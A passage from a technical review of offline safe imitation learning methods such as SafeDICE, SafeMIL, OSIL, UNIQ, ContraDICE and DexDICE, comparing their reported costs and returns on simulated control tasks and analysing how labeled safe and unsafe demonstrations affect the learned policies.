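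The claim that OSIL outperforms the best baseline by nearly 2.8 times is based on scores averaged over all six tasks. Burnwal and colleagues don't explain the calculation, but it appears to be a ratio of average normalized costs. That ratio depends on the reference policy. Suppose a baseline has a cost of 60 and the new method has a cost of 30, half as much. If the reference policy's cost is 15, the two costs exceed it by 45 and 15, so the new method looks three times as good. If the reference cost is 25, the new method looks seven times as good.

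The figures of 2.8 and 3.7 cannot show whether OSIL or SafeMIL is better, because one is apparently a ratio of averages and the other a median of ratios, and the reference policies and archives also differ.

Neither scale shows whether a policy satisfies a given cost limit. A score of zero only means that the policy has the same cost as the reference policy, which may exceed the limit. Reporting raw costs next to the limit would show this directly.

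### UNIQ's results

*UNIQ* does report raw costs. It tests the methods on four Safety Gym tasks, with three archives for each. Every archive holds 1,600 unsafe trajectories and either 1,600, 400 or 100 safe ones. The cost limit is 50 for the car's Button task and 25 for the others. The table shows the mean cost, with the return in parentheses.

| Task | Safe share | BC | DWBC | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
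| Point, Goal | 50% | 42.7 (26.8) | 33.0 (26.5) | 36.3 (26.6) | 23.5 (20.7) |
| Point, Goal | 20% | 48.8 (27.1) | 45.8 (26.9) | 46.8 (27.0) | 27.1 (23.4) |
| Point, Goal | 6% | 51.0 (27.1) | 50.2 (27.1) | 50.7 (27.1) | 40.6 (26.4) |
| Car, Goal | 50% | 43.4 (32.0) | 30.5 (28.1) | 36.4 (29.8) | 15.4 (21.0) |
| Car, Goal | 20% | 52.0 (34.1) | 47.4 (32.8) | 50.5 (33.5) | 31.0 (27.9) |
| Car, Goal | 6% | 56.2 (35.2) | 55.3 (35.0) | 55.5 (35.1) | 53.1 (34.3) |
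| Point, Button | 50% | 92.9 (25.9) | 61.5 (22.0) | 66.5 (23.0) | 12.2 (8.8) |
| Point, Button | 20% | 118.7 (29.2) | 113.2 (28.3) | 114.6 (28.8) | 19.1 (10.3) |
| Point, Button | 6% | 130.9 (30.6) | 131.5 (30.4) | 128.6 (30.3) | 55.5 (14.9) |
| Car, Button | 50% | 132.3 (14.1) | 101.0 (10.1) | 116.2 (11.8) | 35.9 (2.3) |
| Car, Button | 20% | 191.4 (21.0) | 178.0 (18.7) | 198.1 (21.4) | 65.8 (5.1) |
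| Car, Button | 6% | 223.7 (24.8) | 220.9 (24.1) | 232.5 (24.7) | 144.0 (14.0) |

UNIQ has the lowest cost in all twelve settings, and its mean cost is below the limit in five. None of the other methods gets below the limit in any setting. Two of those methods are baselines that the table leaves out. Ordinary inverse Q-learning imitates the whole archive, and inverse preference learning (IPL) learns a value function from ranked pairs of trajectories. IPL has a higher mean cost than the plain clone in eleven of the twelve settings.

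UNIQ's low costs come with low returns. With half of the archive safe, its return was about 18% below the safe policy's on the two Goal tasks and about 44% below on the two Button tasks. One would expect this overshooting from a method that maximizes the distance to unsafe behavior. A ranking by cost alone rewards it, so a fair comparison with SafeDICE has to consider both cost and return. On the car's Button task, for example, UNIQ's cost was almost three quarters lower than the clone's, but its return was also more than four fifths lower.

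### Why does SafeDICE do worse in later papers?

SafeDICE had a lower cost than DWBC on all five tasks in the SafeDICE paper. In UNIQ's experiments, DWBC had the lower cost in eleven of the twelve settings, though often by less than the margin of error. The two papers tested different versions of DWBC, which share a discriminator but use different weights.

Comparing SafeDICE with plain cloning is a better test, because cloning is the same method in every paper. In UNIQ's experiments, with half of the archive safe, SafeDICE closed 31% of the gap between the clone and the safe policy on the Point robot's Goal task, and 39% on its Button task. By Jang and colleagues' figures, it closed 32% on both. UNIQ's developers trained their own policies to generate the data, so their results are a fairly good replication of SafeDICE's modest gains. The gains almost disappear when safe trajectories are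 rare.

SafeDICE's results on DSRL are less favorable. In SafeMIL's experiments, its mean cost was lower than the clone's on three tasks and higher on the other three. The reduction exceeded the margin of error only on Circle. In OSIL's experiments, SafeDICE performed about the same as the clone on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues suggest in the OSIL paper that this is because SafeDICE assumes every unlabeled trajectory has either low or high cost, whereas the trajectories in OSIL's archive span the full range of costs.

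This explanation is plausible for OSIL's data but cannot fully account for SafeDICE's results. SafeMIL's archive contained only trajectories from the lowest and highest quarters by cost, much as SafeDICE assumes, but SafeDICE still did no better than the clone on most of SafeMIL's tasks.

Another possibility is that α̂, SafeDICE's estimate of the unsafe share, came out too low, since one very high discriminator output on the unlabeled data is enough to pull it down. OSIL's data make this easy because the labeled trajectories are also in the archive. On Circle, each of the 50 labeled trajectories makes up 1/50 of the labeled data and 1/673 of the unlabeled data. A discriminator that memorized them would correctly output about 0.93 for their steps. The estimate would then be

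α̂ = 50/673 ≈ 0.07,

however unsafe the rest of the archive is. If 30% of the archive were unsafe, subtracting 7% would leave an unsafe share of about 24%, and the resulting policy would be hard to tell from a plain clone.

Nobody has tested this explanation, since Burnwal and colleagues do not report α̂. Some evidence also counts against it. They set the gradient penalty to 10, while Jang and colleagues used 0.1, and a stronger penalty makes memorization harder and should raise α̂. A low α̂ also doesn't explain why SafeDICE's average cost on SafeMIL's Swimmer task was 53 above the clone's, unless that was chance. Printing α̂ during training, or repeating the runs with α fixed at 0.3, would show whether the explanation is right.

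The other settings could matter just as much. Burnwal and colleagues trained every network with a thirtieth of the learning rate (0.00001) and a quarter of the batch size used in SafeDICE's original experiments. They used the same settings to treat all methods equally, but settings that suit one method may leave another undertrained. SafeMIL's archive was also a tenth the size of the smallest one Jang and colleagues used for their main results.

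A coding error seems less likely. In both papers, the formula for SafeDICE's advantage leaves out −ν(s). Without this term, the loss would have no minimum, because lowering ν by the same amount in every state would always reduce the loss. The omission is probably a misprint, since Burnwal and colleagues say they ran the code published by SafeDICE's developers for OSIL's comparisons.

### Which comparisons are missing?

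SafeMIL, OSIL and UNIQ each outperform SafeDICE in their own papers, but none of the papers compares its method with the other two. Their shared baselines allow only a rough comparison. On Circle, PPL had a much lower cost than SafeMIL, and OSIL had a lower cost than PPL, which suggests that OSIL would beat SafeMIL there. However, PPL learned from different data in the two comparisons, which may have changed its cost enough to account for the apparent ranking.

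UNIQ's scores are even harder to compare with the others. Its Goal and Button tasks have the same names as DSRL's, but its trajectories came from different policies, and its datasets were about ten times as large as SafeMIL's. A direct comparison would require the same dataset and equal tuning effort for every method, along with raw costs and returns for every task. The UNIQ paper partly addresses this by also testing its methods on the data from SafeDICE's paper.

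The experiments in all four papers take place in simulation. The researchers did not train on driving logs or text, or run a policy on a physical robot, although accident recordings and offensive chatbot replies are the standard motivating examples. The unsafe demonstrations come from trained policies that violate a constraint often and in similar ways. Real accidents are rarer and more varied, so their common features may be harder to learn.

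## What happens when the data do not fit the assumptions?

A real archive would depart from the blend equation in several ways, and some of these do much more harm than others.

### Unsafe behavior with no labeled example

Suppose some drivers react to the amber light by swerving into the next lane, and none of the labeled recordings shows a swerve. The density ratio x for swerving is then zero, the same as for braking. A method that learns only from x has no basis for treating the two actions differently.

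Removing the labeled unsafe behavior makes swerving more common in the remaining data. Suppose the archive is 50% safe drivers, 40% unsafe drivers of the labeled kind, and 10% drivers who always swerve. Exact subtraction removes the 40%, so the swervers' share rises from 10% to 10/60, or about 17%. The table shows the resulting policies, calculated with exact ratios.

| Method | Brake | Coast | Accelerate | Swerve |
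|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 30% | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Exact subtraction (SafeDICE, or DWBC with η = 0.4) | 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| SafeMIL's cost in the large-bag limit, with step weights 1−ĉ | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

SafeMIL's cost does worse here because it also rules out coasting, which is slightly more common in the labeled data than in the archive. Maximizing the distance from unsafe behavior can do even worse. Under the assumptions used earlier for the amber light, one solution to UNIQ's objective swerves 19% of the time. Another swerves about 95% of the time and scores better, because the distance grows when a policy concentrates on behavior that is rare in the archive.

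Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge in the OSIL paper that an agent may fail to avoid unsafe behaviors missing from the labeled data. No experiment on SafeDICE, SafeMIL or OSIL removes one kind of violation from the labels and then measures how often the policy commits it.

The closest test is a gridworld experiment in which Jang and colleagues mixed two unsafe policies in different proportions in the labeled and unlabeled data. They report that SafeDICE avoided both unsafe routes completely, while the baselines either followed an unsafe route or failed to fully recover the safe one. Because the labeled data included both unsafe routes, the experiment does not show what happens when one is missing from the labels.

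The result is also better than SafeDICE's formula would predict for a large mismatch. Suppose half of the archive's runs are unsafe, with 20% of those taking the first unsafe route and 80% the second, while the labeled runs split 80:20. On the first route d_U/d_N is 0.1/0.8, so α̂ cannot exceed 0.125. Even if SafeDICE subtracts the labeled distribution with that maximum weight, 43% of the runs in the resulting target still take the second unsafe route. Jang and colleagues do not state their proportions or the α̂ that SafeDICE chose, so the mismatch may have been mild.

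Seo and colleagues ran SafeDICE on 38 tasks, and it exceeded the cost limit on 20 of them. They attribute this to unsafe demonstrations that covered too little of the unsafe behavior. However, COptiDICE exceeded the limit on 19 tasks even though it had the true rewards and costs. They attribute those failures to COptiDICE's penalty for departing from the data's distribution, which they say makes safety brittle when the data are poor. SafeDICE has the same kind of penalty, so that could explain its failures too. Retraining SafeDICE with added labeled examples of the missing behavior would distinguish between the two explanations.

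### Trips that are neither safe nor unsafe

SafeDICE assumes two clean classes of trajectories. The archive that Burnwal and colleagues built for SafeMIL fits this assumption because it leaves out trajectories with mid-range costs, but the OSIL archive includes them and fits less well. In OSIL's Swimmer archive, the average trajectory has a cost of 110, not far below the average of 155 for the labeled trajectories. On Walker2d, the two averages are 125 and 616.

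Their objection to the assumption is about whole trajectories, but the blend equation is about state-action pairs. A driver who behaves like a safe driver at half of the amber lights and like an unsafe one at the other half has an intermediate cost, but this driver's actions at the light are an equal mixture of d_P and d_N. If safe, unsafe and intermediate drivers each contribute a third of the archive, it is still a blend with α = 0.5, and subtraction also removes the unsafe half of the intermediate drivers' behavior.

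Intermediate trips cause trouble when the behavior itself is milder. In the earlier speed example, safe drivers average 50 km/h and unsafe drivers 60 km/h. Suppose the archive also contains an equally large group that averages 55 km/h, and all three groups have a standard deviation of 5 km/h. With exact ratios, SafeDICE's rule gives α̂ = 1/3, and subtraction removes only the fastest group. The resulting target is half safe and half intermediate. It exceeds 60 km/h on 9% of steps, compared with 23% in the archive and 2% for safe drivers.

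Whether 9% is too much depends on the cost limit b, which the learner does not know. The labels identify examples of the worst driving without marking the limit of acceptable driving.

A method that overshoots has an advantage in this example. SafeMIL's large-bag cost switches from 0 to 1 at 56 km/h, only 1 km/h higher than without the intermediate group, so step weights of 1−ĉ would remove all driving above 60 km/h, along with the safe drivers' occasional speeds between 56 and 60. A similar effect may have helped OSIL on its mixed-cost archives, but Burnwal and colleagues changed several parts of the method at once, so the cause is unclear. Training SafeDICE and OSIL on archives of equal size, with and without the middle trajectories, would test their objection directly.

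### Safe drivers who are slower

Unsafe demonstrators may also be better at the task. On SafeDICE's Button task, their average return is 21.9, compared with 8.3 for the safe demonstrators. Pressing buttons quickly therefore distinguishes the unsafe policy from the safe one, so a learner that removes unsafe behavior will also press fewer buttons.

SafeDICE's drop in return on Button is close to what its lower cost implies. The unsafe shares estimated earlier from average cost were 56% for the plain clone and 38% for SafeDICE. Blends of safe and unsafe demonstrations with those shares would have returns of 15.9 and 13.5, a fall of 15%. SafeDICE's normalized return was 19% below the clone's. If the normalized scale starts near a return of zero, most of that fall comes from copying the safe demonstrators more closely. A perfect copy of them would earn about half the clone's return, so a high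 return on Button is a sign of remaining unsafe behavior.

A more awkward case is an archive with a few drivers who are both fast and safe. Suppose 40% of trips are slow and safe, 10% are fast and safe, and 50% are fast and unsafe, with the unsafe drivers also tailgating. On an open road, where speed does no harm, subtraction with the correct α leaves fast driving at 20%, which is its share among safe drivers. But x is 1.67 for fast driving on that road, so a cost that switches on above x = 1 would eliminate it. Methods that overshoot therefore lose harmless skills whenever the unsafe demonstrators are more skilled than the safe ones.

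The archive can also contain trips by incompetent drivers. A driver who never leaves the car park appears in no crash recording, so x is zero and the trip keeps its full weight, as swerving did. OSIL's cloning term copies this trip along with the good ones, and its cost critic does not penalize a parked car, so the method needs an archive in which most trips have high returns.

Burnwal and colleagues tried relaxing the requirement on Circle and Goal. They added low-reward trajectories to the labeled set and let the archive include trajectories with low or high reward, whatever their cost. No method learned a safe policy. They point out that low reward can come from standing still, going back and forth or heading in any wrong direction, so a small labeled set contains few examples of each behavior and has little room for high-cost examples. The policies still earned high returns because high-return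 trajectories dominate the archive. Burnwal and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the labeled set, though the experiment changed both datasets at once.

### How many labels are enough?

Jang and colleagues trained on the walking robot with 50, 20, 10 and 5 labeled trajectories. SafeDICE's lead over the other methods widened as the labeled trajectories became fewer. PPL matched SafeDICE with 50 but depended heavily on how many it had. DWBC was insensitive to the number but less safe throughout. Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on Circle with the same four amounts. Every method gradually became less safe with fewer labeled trajectories, but OSIL remained the safest at each amount.

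SafeDICE may have depended less on the number of labeled unsafe demonstrations because its data were less varied. All of the walking robot's unsafe runs come from one policy that often breaks the speed limit, so five runs of a thousand steps already give 5,000 examples of that policy's behavior. Burnwal and colleagues attribute OSIL's decline with fewer demonstrations to poorer coverage of the unsafe behaviors, which is consistent with its labeled demonstrations coming from a more varied collection.

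The number of labels needed depends on how many ways a trip can be unsafe. If one kind of violation accounts for a fraction p of unsafe trips, a random sample of n labeled unsafe trips will include no examples of it with probability (1−p)^n.

| Share of unsafe trips | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
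| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

Fifty labeled unsafe trips will usually include a violation that occurs in 5% of unsafe trips, but not one that occurs in 1%. These figures assume that the labeled trips are a random sample of all unsafe trips. Crash recordings are not a random sample because they underrepresent dangerous habits that rarely cause a crash.

### Mislabeled safe trips

Burnwal and colleagues also replaced 20% of the labeled trajectories on Circle with samples from the archive. OSIL still did better than all the baselines. Its performance declined as the share of replaced trajectories rose from 0% to 10%, 20% and 50%. They call the method robust to label noise.

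This type of noise is mild, as a calculation that is not in their paper shows. If a fraction f of the labels are random draws from the archive, the labeled distribution becomes (1−f) d_N + f d_U, and the density ratio becomes

x′ = (1−f) x + f.

This is a straight line in x, so pairs keep their order from most to least safe. Since x′ is above 1 exactly when x is, SafeMIL's large-bag cost does not change. SafeDICE's rule also corrects for the noise. With α = 0.5 and f = 0.2, α̂ rises to 0.56, but a fifth of what the rule subtracts is a copy of the archive, and the result after rescaling is again d_P. DWBC with η fixed at 0.5 would subtract too little and leave an unsafe share of 10%. With exact ratios, random mislabeling therefore does not harm two of the three methods. The decline that Burnwal and colleagues measured probably comes from the weaker contrast between the datasets, which makes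 a finite sample less informative.

Systematic mistakes are much more damaging. Suppose 20% of the labeled trips are harmless breakdowns filed with the crashes, and such breakdowns make up 1% of the archive. Then α̂ cannot exceed 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. In an archive that is half unsafe, SafeDICE would remove all the breakdowns but reduce the unsafe share only from 50% to 48%. Burnwal and colleagues also warn that people who choose the examples can pass their own biases on to the policy, as chatbot users would if they reported opinions they dislike as toxic. None of the published noise tests covers systematic mistakes.

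### The mix and size of the archive

Jang and colleagues varied the share of unsafe demonstrations in the walking robot's archive from 20% to 80%, and SafeDICE outperformed the baselines on all four mixtures. They conclude that it suits real problems regardless of the proportions. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task, especially the one on which SafeDICE performs best.

The subtraction formula suggests that the proportions matter when the estimates are imperfect. If α̂ is half the true α, the unsafe share of the remaining data is (α/2)/(1 − α/2).

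| True unsafe share α | Unsafe share left when α̂ = α/2 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 33% | 20% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 94% | 89% |

A relative error in α that is tolerable in a mostly safe archive leaves a mostly unsafe one nearly unchanged. The last row corresponds to the hardest mixture in *UNIQ*, where SafeDICE performed almost the same as the plain clone. A carmaker's archive probably falls in the upper rows, since most trips are safe. An accurate α matters most when an archive has few safe trajectories to copy.

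In their OSIL experiments, Burnwal and colleagues reduced the Circle archive from 673 trajectories to 500, 200 and 100 while keeping 50 labeled ones. Safety declined gradually, and OSIL stayed ahead of the baselines. The obvious reason for the decline is that OSIL had less data to clone. The mixture may also have changed, because OSIL's archive includes the labeled trajectories. If all 50 stayed in each reduced archive, their share rose from 7% of the full archive to half of the smallest.

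### Choosing settings without trial runs

Jang and colleagues chose DWBC's η and the likelihood penalty's λ by trial runs in the simulator, which a real user could not do. The newer methods still have this problem. SafeMIL uses β = 0.5 and K = 128 on all six tasks, which is reassuring, but β has a strong effect. Halving it to 0.25 would turn a tenfold difference between two trajectories' weights into a hundredfold one. OSIL is sensitive to its base penalty μ̄, and Burnwal and colleagues do not explain how a user should choose it for a new task. A real user would also have to decide when to stop training without the help of trial runs.

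One possible check follows from the blend equation, though the papers on SafeDICE, SafeMIL and OSIL do not try it. Averages over safe behavior can be written as differences between averages over the two datasets:

E_{d_P}[log π] = (E_{d_U}[log π] − α E_{d_N}[log π]) / (1−α).

The left side measures how well a policy predicts what safe drivers do, and it is highest for the safe policy. A user could compute the right side without safe labels, on trajectories held out from training, and keep the candidate with the highest score. At the amber light, the safe policy scores −0.67, the plain clone −1.09, subtraction with η = 0.4 −0.78, and subtraction with η = 0.8 −0.77. Subtracting too much therefore lowers the score, as does leaving some unsafe behavior in the policy.

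The score could help choose β, K or μ̄, but not η, because computing it requires α and it favors whichever policy subtracts that amount. Small errors in α can also change the score substantially. If a policy assigns a log-probability of −20 to accelerating and the user assumes α = 0.55 when it is 0.5, the score rises by about 1.3, more than any of the differences above. The score covers only the recorded states, so it would miss errors that build up during a run, and it cannot detect a violation that no label shows.

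The user could remove most of this fragility by reviewing a sample of the archive and averaging log π directly over the trips confirmed as safe, instead of taking a difference between two large numbers. The review would also give an estimate of α.

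## What do labeled safe demonstrations add?

Suppose the carmaker also has a reviewer confirm that a few trips were safe from start to finish. The learner then has samples from d_P, the distribution that it previously had to infer by subtraction. These samples make the unsafe share α identifiable, because solving the blend equation for α gives

α = (d_P − d_U) / (d_P − d_N)

at any state-action pair where safe and unsafe drivers differ. At the amber light, braking gives (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0) = 0.5. This works even if safe drivers occasionally do everything that unsafe drivers do.

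Safe labels also help with unlabeled dangers, such as the swerving in the previous section. Safe trips contain no swerves, so d_P/d_U is zero for swerving, and cloning weighted by this ratio does not imitate the swerves. This weight requires neither α nor unsafe labels.

Unsafe demonstrations would add little if safe ones were plentiful. ContraDICE is designed for learners with very few good demonstrations, and DexDICE for learners whose safe demonstrators perform poorly.

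### ContraDICE: a target and something to avoid

*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* gives the learner a few good trajectories, a few bad ones and a large archive. With d_G and d_B as the good and bad distributions, ContraDICE's objective is

minimize over d: KL(d ‖ d_G) − ξ KL(d ‖ d_B), subject to the Bellman flow constraint.

The coefficient ξ (α in the paper) sets how strongly the bad data repel the policy. Splitting the logarithms gives

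(1−ξ) KL(d ‖ d_U) − E_d[Ψ], where Ψ = log(d_G/d_U) − ξ log(d_B/d_U).

This objective has the same form as the earlier one without good data, and it is convex when ξ is at most 1. The condition depends only on ξ, so it can hold with one good trajectory and 25 bad ones.

As before, convexity does not keep the objective finite if unsafe drivers never brake. With the smoothed amber-light data, where unsafe drivers brake 1% of the time, the solution is

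d ∝ d_G (d_G/d_B)^(ξ/(1−ξ)).

If the good drivers are the safe ones, this policy never accelerates. It brakes 60% of the time at ξ = 0, 81% at ξ = 0.2 and 99% at ξ = 0.5, and coasts the rest of the time. With exact ratios, the bad data therefore only move the policy away from its target. But they can help when there are too few good trajectories to estimate d_G/d_U well.

Applying Lagrange multipliers to this problem produces an unstable exponential loss, as it did for SafeDICE. The developers replace the exponential with a straight line that lies below it, using e^t ≥ 1 + t. After dropping a constant, they train a value function Q by solving

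minimize over Q: (1−γ) E_{ρ₀}[V(s)] − E_{d_U}[exp(Ψ/(1−ξ)) (Q(s,a) − γ E_{s′}[V(s′)])],

where V(s) is a soft maximum of Q over actions. Multiplying d_U by exp(Ψ/(1−ξ)) gives the solution above, up to a constant. The loss is thus inverse Q-learning, the method on which UNIQ builds, with the reweighted archive in the role of the expert. A quadratic penalty keeps the implied rewards from diverging.

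Two classifiers estimate the ratios in Ψ, and behavior cloning weighted by exp(Q/β) produces the policy. Clipping the exponent in the original exponential loss prevented numerical failures, but the resulting policies scored lower and sometimes failed to learn the task.

### How much is a bad demonstration worth?

The developers tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets of simulated walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. Each had one labeled good trajectory, 10 or 25 labeled bad ones, and an archive of a full collection of poorer trajectories mixed with 1 to 100 good ones. The table shows average returns on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores about 100.

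| Data used | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One good trajectory | Plain cloning | 2.9 |
| Archive | Plain cloning | 26.4 |
| Archive and bad trajectories | SafeDICE | 19.5 |
| Archive and one good trajectory | ContraDICE with ξ = 0 | 78.8 |
| All three | ContraDICE | 94.1 |

Only the last two rows compare labels while keeping the method the same. Adding bad trajectories raised the score on every dataset, by 15 points on average, although five datasets account for about two thirds of the gain. Setting ξ separately for each dataset gave the full method an advantage over the version without ξ.

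They also varied the number of labels. ContraDICE reached its best performance with either one good trajectory and 10 bad ones, or three to five good ones alone. From this they estimate that two to five bad trajectories are worth about one good one.

That rate may not apply to unsafe driving. The "bad" trajectories came from random or half-trained policies, clones, incomplete runs and, on some tasks, human demonstrators. The experiments measured return, not safety, so the labels marked poor performance. Most of each archive came from the same source as its bad labels, so a few labels could identify nearly everything the learner should ignore. Dangerous trips in a carmaker's archive would be rarer and more varied. No experiment tested ContraDICE without good trajectories, so the rate applies only to a learner that already has at least one.

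Labeled bad demonstrations matter less when there are many labeled good ones. On the walking tasks, ILID, which uses only good and unlabeled data, could outperform the ξ = 0 version of ContraDICE once it had enough good trajectories. ILID discards steps that do not connect to good behavior, while ContraDICE may give some poor steps high weights.

ContraDICE also needs tuning. On one hopping-robot dataset, its score rose from 5 at β = 1 to 20 at β = 15 and 94 at β = 30, although its developers say that β needs little tuning.

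### DexDICE: safe demonstrations as a limit on where the policy may go

DexDICE, by Seo and colleagues, uses no unsafe labels. It learns from a safe set D_S, whose returns may be low; a performance set D_H, whose costs may be high; and an unlabeled archive. Seo and colleagues drew D_H from pools in which 3% to 52% of the trajectories were safe, depending on the task, without labels showing the learner which ones.

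To avoid copying the safe demonstrators' slowness, DexDICE imitates the performance demonstrators within the region that the safe ones cover:

minimize over d: KL(d ‖ d_H), subject to the Bellman flow constraint and d(s,a) = 0 wherever d_S(s,a) = 0.

The second condition is the support constraint. In the following calculated example, cars on a motorway travel at one of three speeds.

| Policy | 80 km/h | 100 km/h | 130 km/h |
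|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrators | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Performance demonstrators | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Equal KL penalties toward both | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| DexDICE's objective | 20% | 80% | 0% |

DexDICE removes 130 km/h and keeps the fast drivers' proportions for the other two speeds. The constraint works only if the fast drivers sometimes drive at one of those two speeds, because if they always drove at 130 km/h, no permitted policy would resemble them.

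The solution follows the same steps as SafeDICE's. The weight is w = exp(A − 1), with

A(s,a) = log(d_H/d_U) + λ 1_S(s,a) + γ E_{s′}[ν(s′)] − ν(s),

where 1_S is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it. The multiplier λ raises the weights inside the region by a factor of e^λ. The constraint holds exactly only as λ grows without limit. On the motorway, λ = 5 would leave 0.7% of driving at 130 km/h.

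Seo and colleagues estimate the safe region by training a classifier on safe and unlabeled pairs and converting its output to the ratio d_S/d_U. They accept every pair whose ratio is above a threshold, which they set so that less than a fraction κ of the pairs in D_S fall below it. They use κ = 0.01 on every task.

### What the safety guarantee requires

Seo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an ideal policy confined to the estimated region spends no time outside the true safe region. The condition on κ is

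κ > κ₀ + √(log(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of safe pairs used to set the threshold and κ₀ is the share of safe behavior that even a perfect classifier would give a low score. The proof assumes that these pairs are independent and that the policy never visits a pair much more often than the archive does. The classifier's error must also be small everywhere, and less than half the lowest score that a perfect classifier would give to sufficiently common safe behavior.

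These conditions are hard to meet. Ten safe trajectories of 1,000 steps each give n = 10,000. At 90% confidence, the square-root term alone is 0.012, which exceeds κ = 0.01. Consecutive steps are also far from independent.

Another assumption is that every step in D_S is safe. But on the benchmark, Seo and colleagues call a trajectory safe if its total cost is below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, so it may contain many violations. Such violations matter more for a support constraint than for distribution matching. If the safe drivers on the motorway spent 2% of their time at 130 km/h, the threshold at κ = 0.01 would allow that speed. The policy that optimizes DexDICE's objective would then copy the fast drivers exactly and spend half its time at that speed.

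The guarantee also doesn't cover DexDICE's final policy. Weighted cloning fits a bell curve over actions, which gives every action some probability, including those outside the estimated region. Moving each proposed action into the region before executing it reduces the problem but modestly lowers return, and some states may have no accepted action.

### DexDICE's results

Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks, with ten safe and ten performance trajectories for each. Its average cost met the limit on 31 tasks, and on 19 it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit, counting ties. A variant of DemoDICE that reweights only the safe demonstrations met the limit on 32 tasks, but its average return was lower than DexDICE's in all three groups of tasks, including simulated driving, where it was 0.33 against 0.50. Another variant, which reweights the whole archive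 and mildly penalizes departures from d_S, met the limit on only 12 tasks. The support constraint thus allowed DexDICE to use the archive's faster behavior without losing much safety.

Seo and colleagues also varied the number of safe trajectories from 2 to 20 on six tasks. DexDICE performed poorly only with 2, which were too few to estimate the safe region reliably. It still worked when only 5% of the safe demonstrations had high returns, but it failed when only 5% of the performance demonstrations were safe, because the two sets of demonstrations then hardly overlapped.

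DexDICE reportedly tolerates moderate corruption of the safe demonstrations, but its threshold suggests a limit to this tolerance. At κ = 0.01, the threshold discards less than 1% of the pairs in D_S, so if 5% of the pairs were unsafe, most of the unsafe pairs would remain in the accepted region.

Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a physical robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. One person recorded 114 runs with a joystick, including ten deliberately careful runs and ten aggressive ones. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the careful runs succeeded in eight trials and took more than twice as long. Ten successes are encouraging but compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

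### What each kind of label costs and what it can show

Unsafe labels are often easy to get because one violation is enough to mark a trip as unsafe, while a reviewer has to check the whole trip to label it safe. *UNIQ* relies on unsafe labels because expert demonstrations may be unavailable or too few. New safe demonstrations can be easier to collect than unsafe ones when researchers can ask someone to drive carefully, as in the robot experiment, since nobody would stage crashes to collect unsafe demonstrations.

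The learner may copy a dangerous behavior that is missing from the unsafe labels, or avoid a harmless maneuver that is missing from the safe labels. The second error usually makes the policy too cautious, but it can also be dangerous. For example, if none of a car's ten labeled safe trips includes an emergency stop, the learner might treat emergency stops as forbidden.

Adding labeled safe demonstrations to unsafe ones can narrow the range in which a safety limit lies, but doesn't locate the limit exactly. If trips at up to 60 km/h are labeled safe and trips at 80 end in crashes, the limit is somewhere between 60 and 80, assuming speed caused the crashes, but the labels don't show whether 65 is acceptable.

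The published results do not show which kind of label makes a policy safer. On the same 38 tasks, DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 and SafeDICE on 18. But the two methods use different algorithms, and Seo and colleagues list SafeDICE's inputs as unsafe and high-return demonstrations, so the gap doesn't measure the value of safe labels. A fair test would train one method on one dataset, gradually replace labeled unsafe demonstrations with labeled safe ones, and measure both cost and return.

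Rule changes also affect safe and unsafe labels differently. Seo and colleagues point out that when a speed limit changes, the safe demonstrations need relabeling or replacing, but the performance demonstrations remain usable. If the limit falls, some safe labels become wrong, while unsafe labels stay correct but don't cover the newly forbidden speeds. Raising the limit makes some unsafe labels wrong and leaves the safe ones correct.
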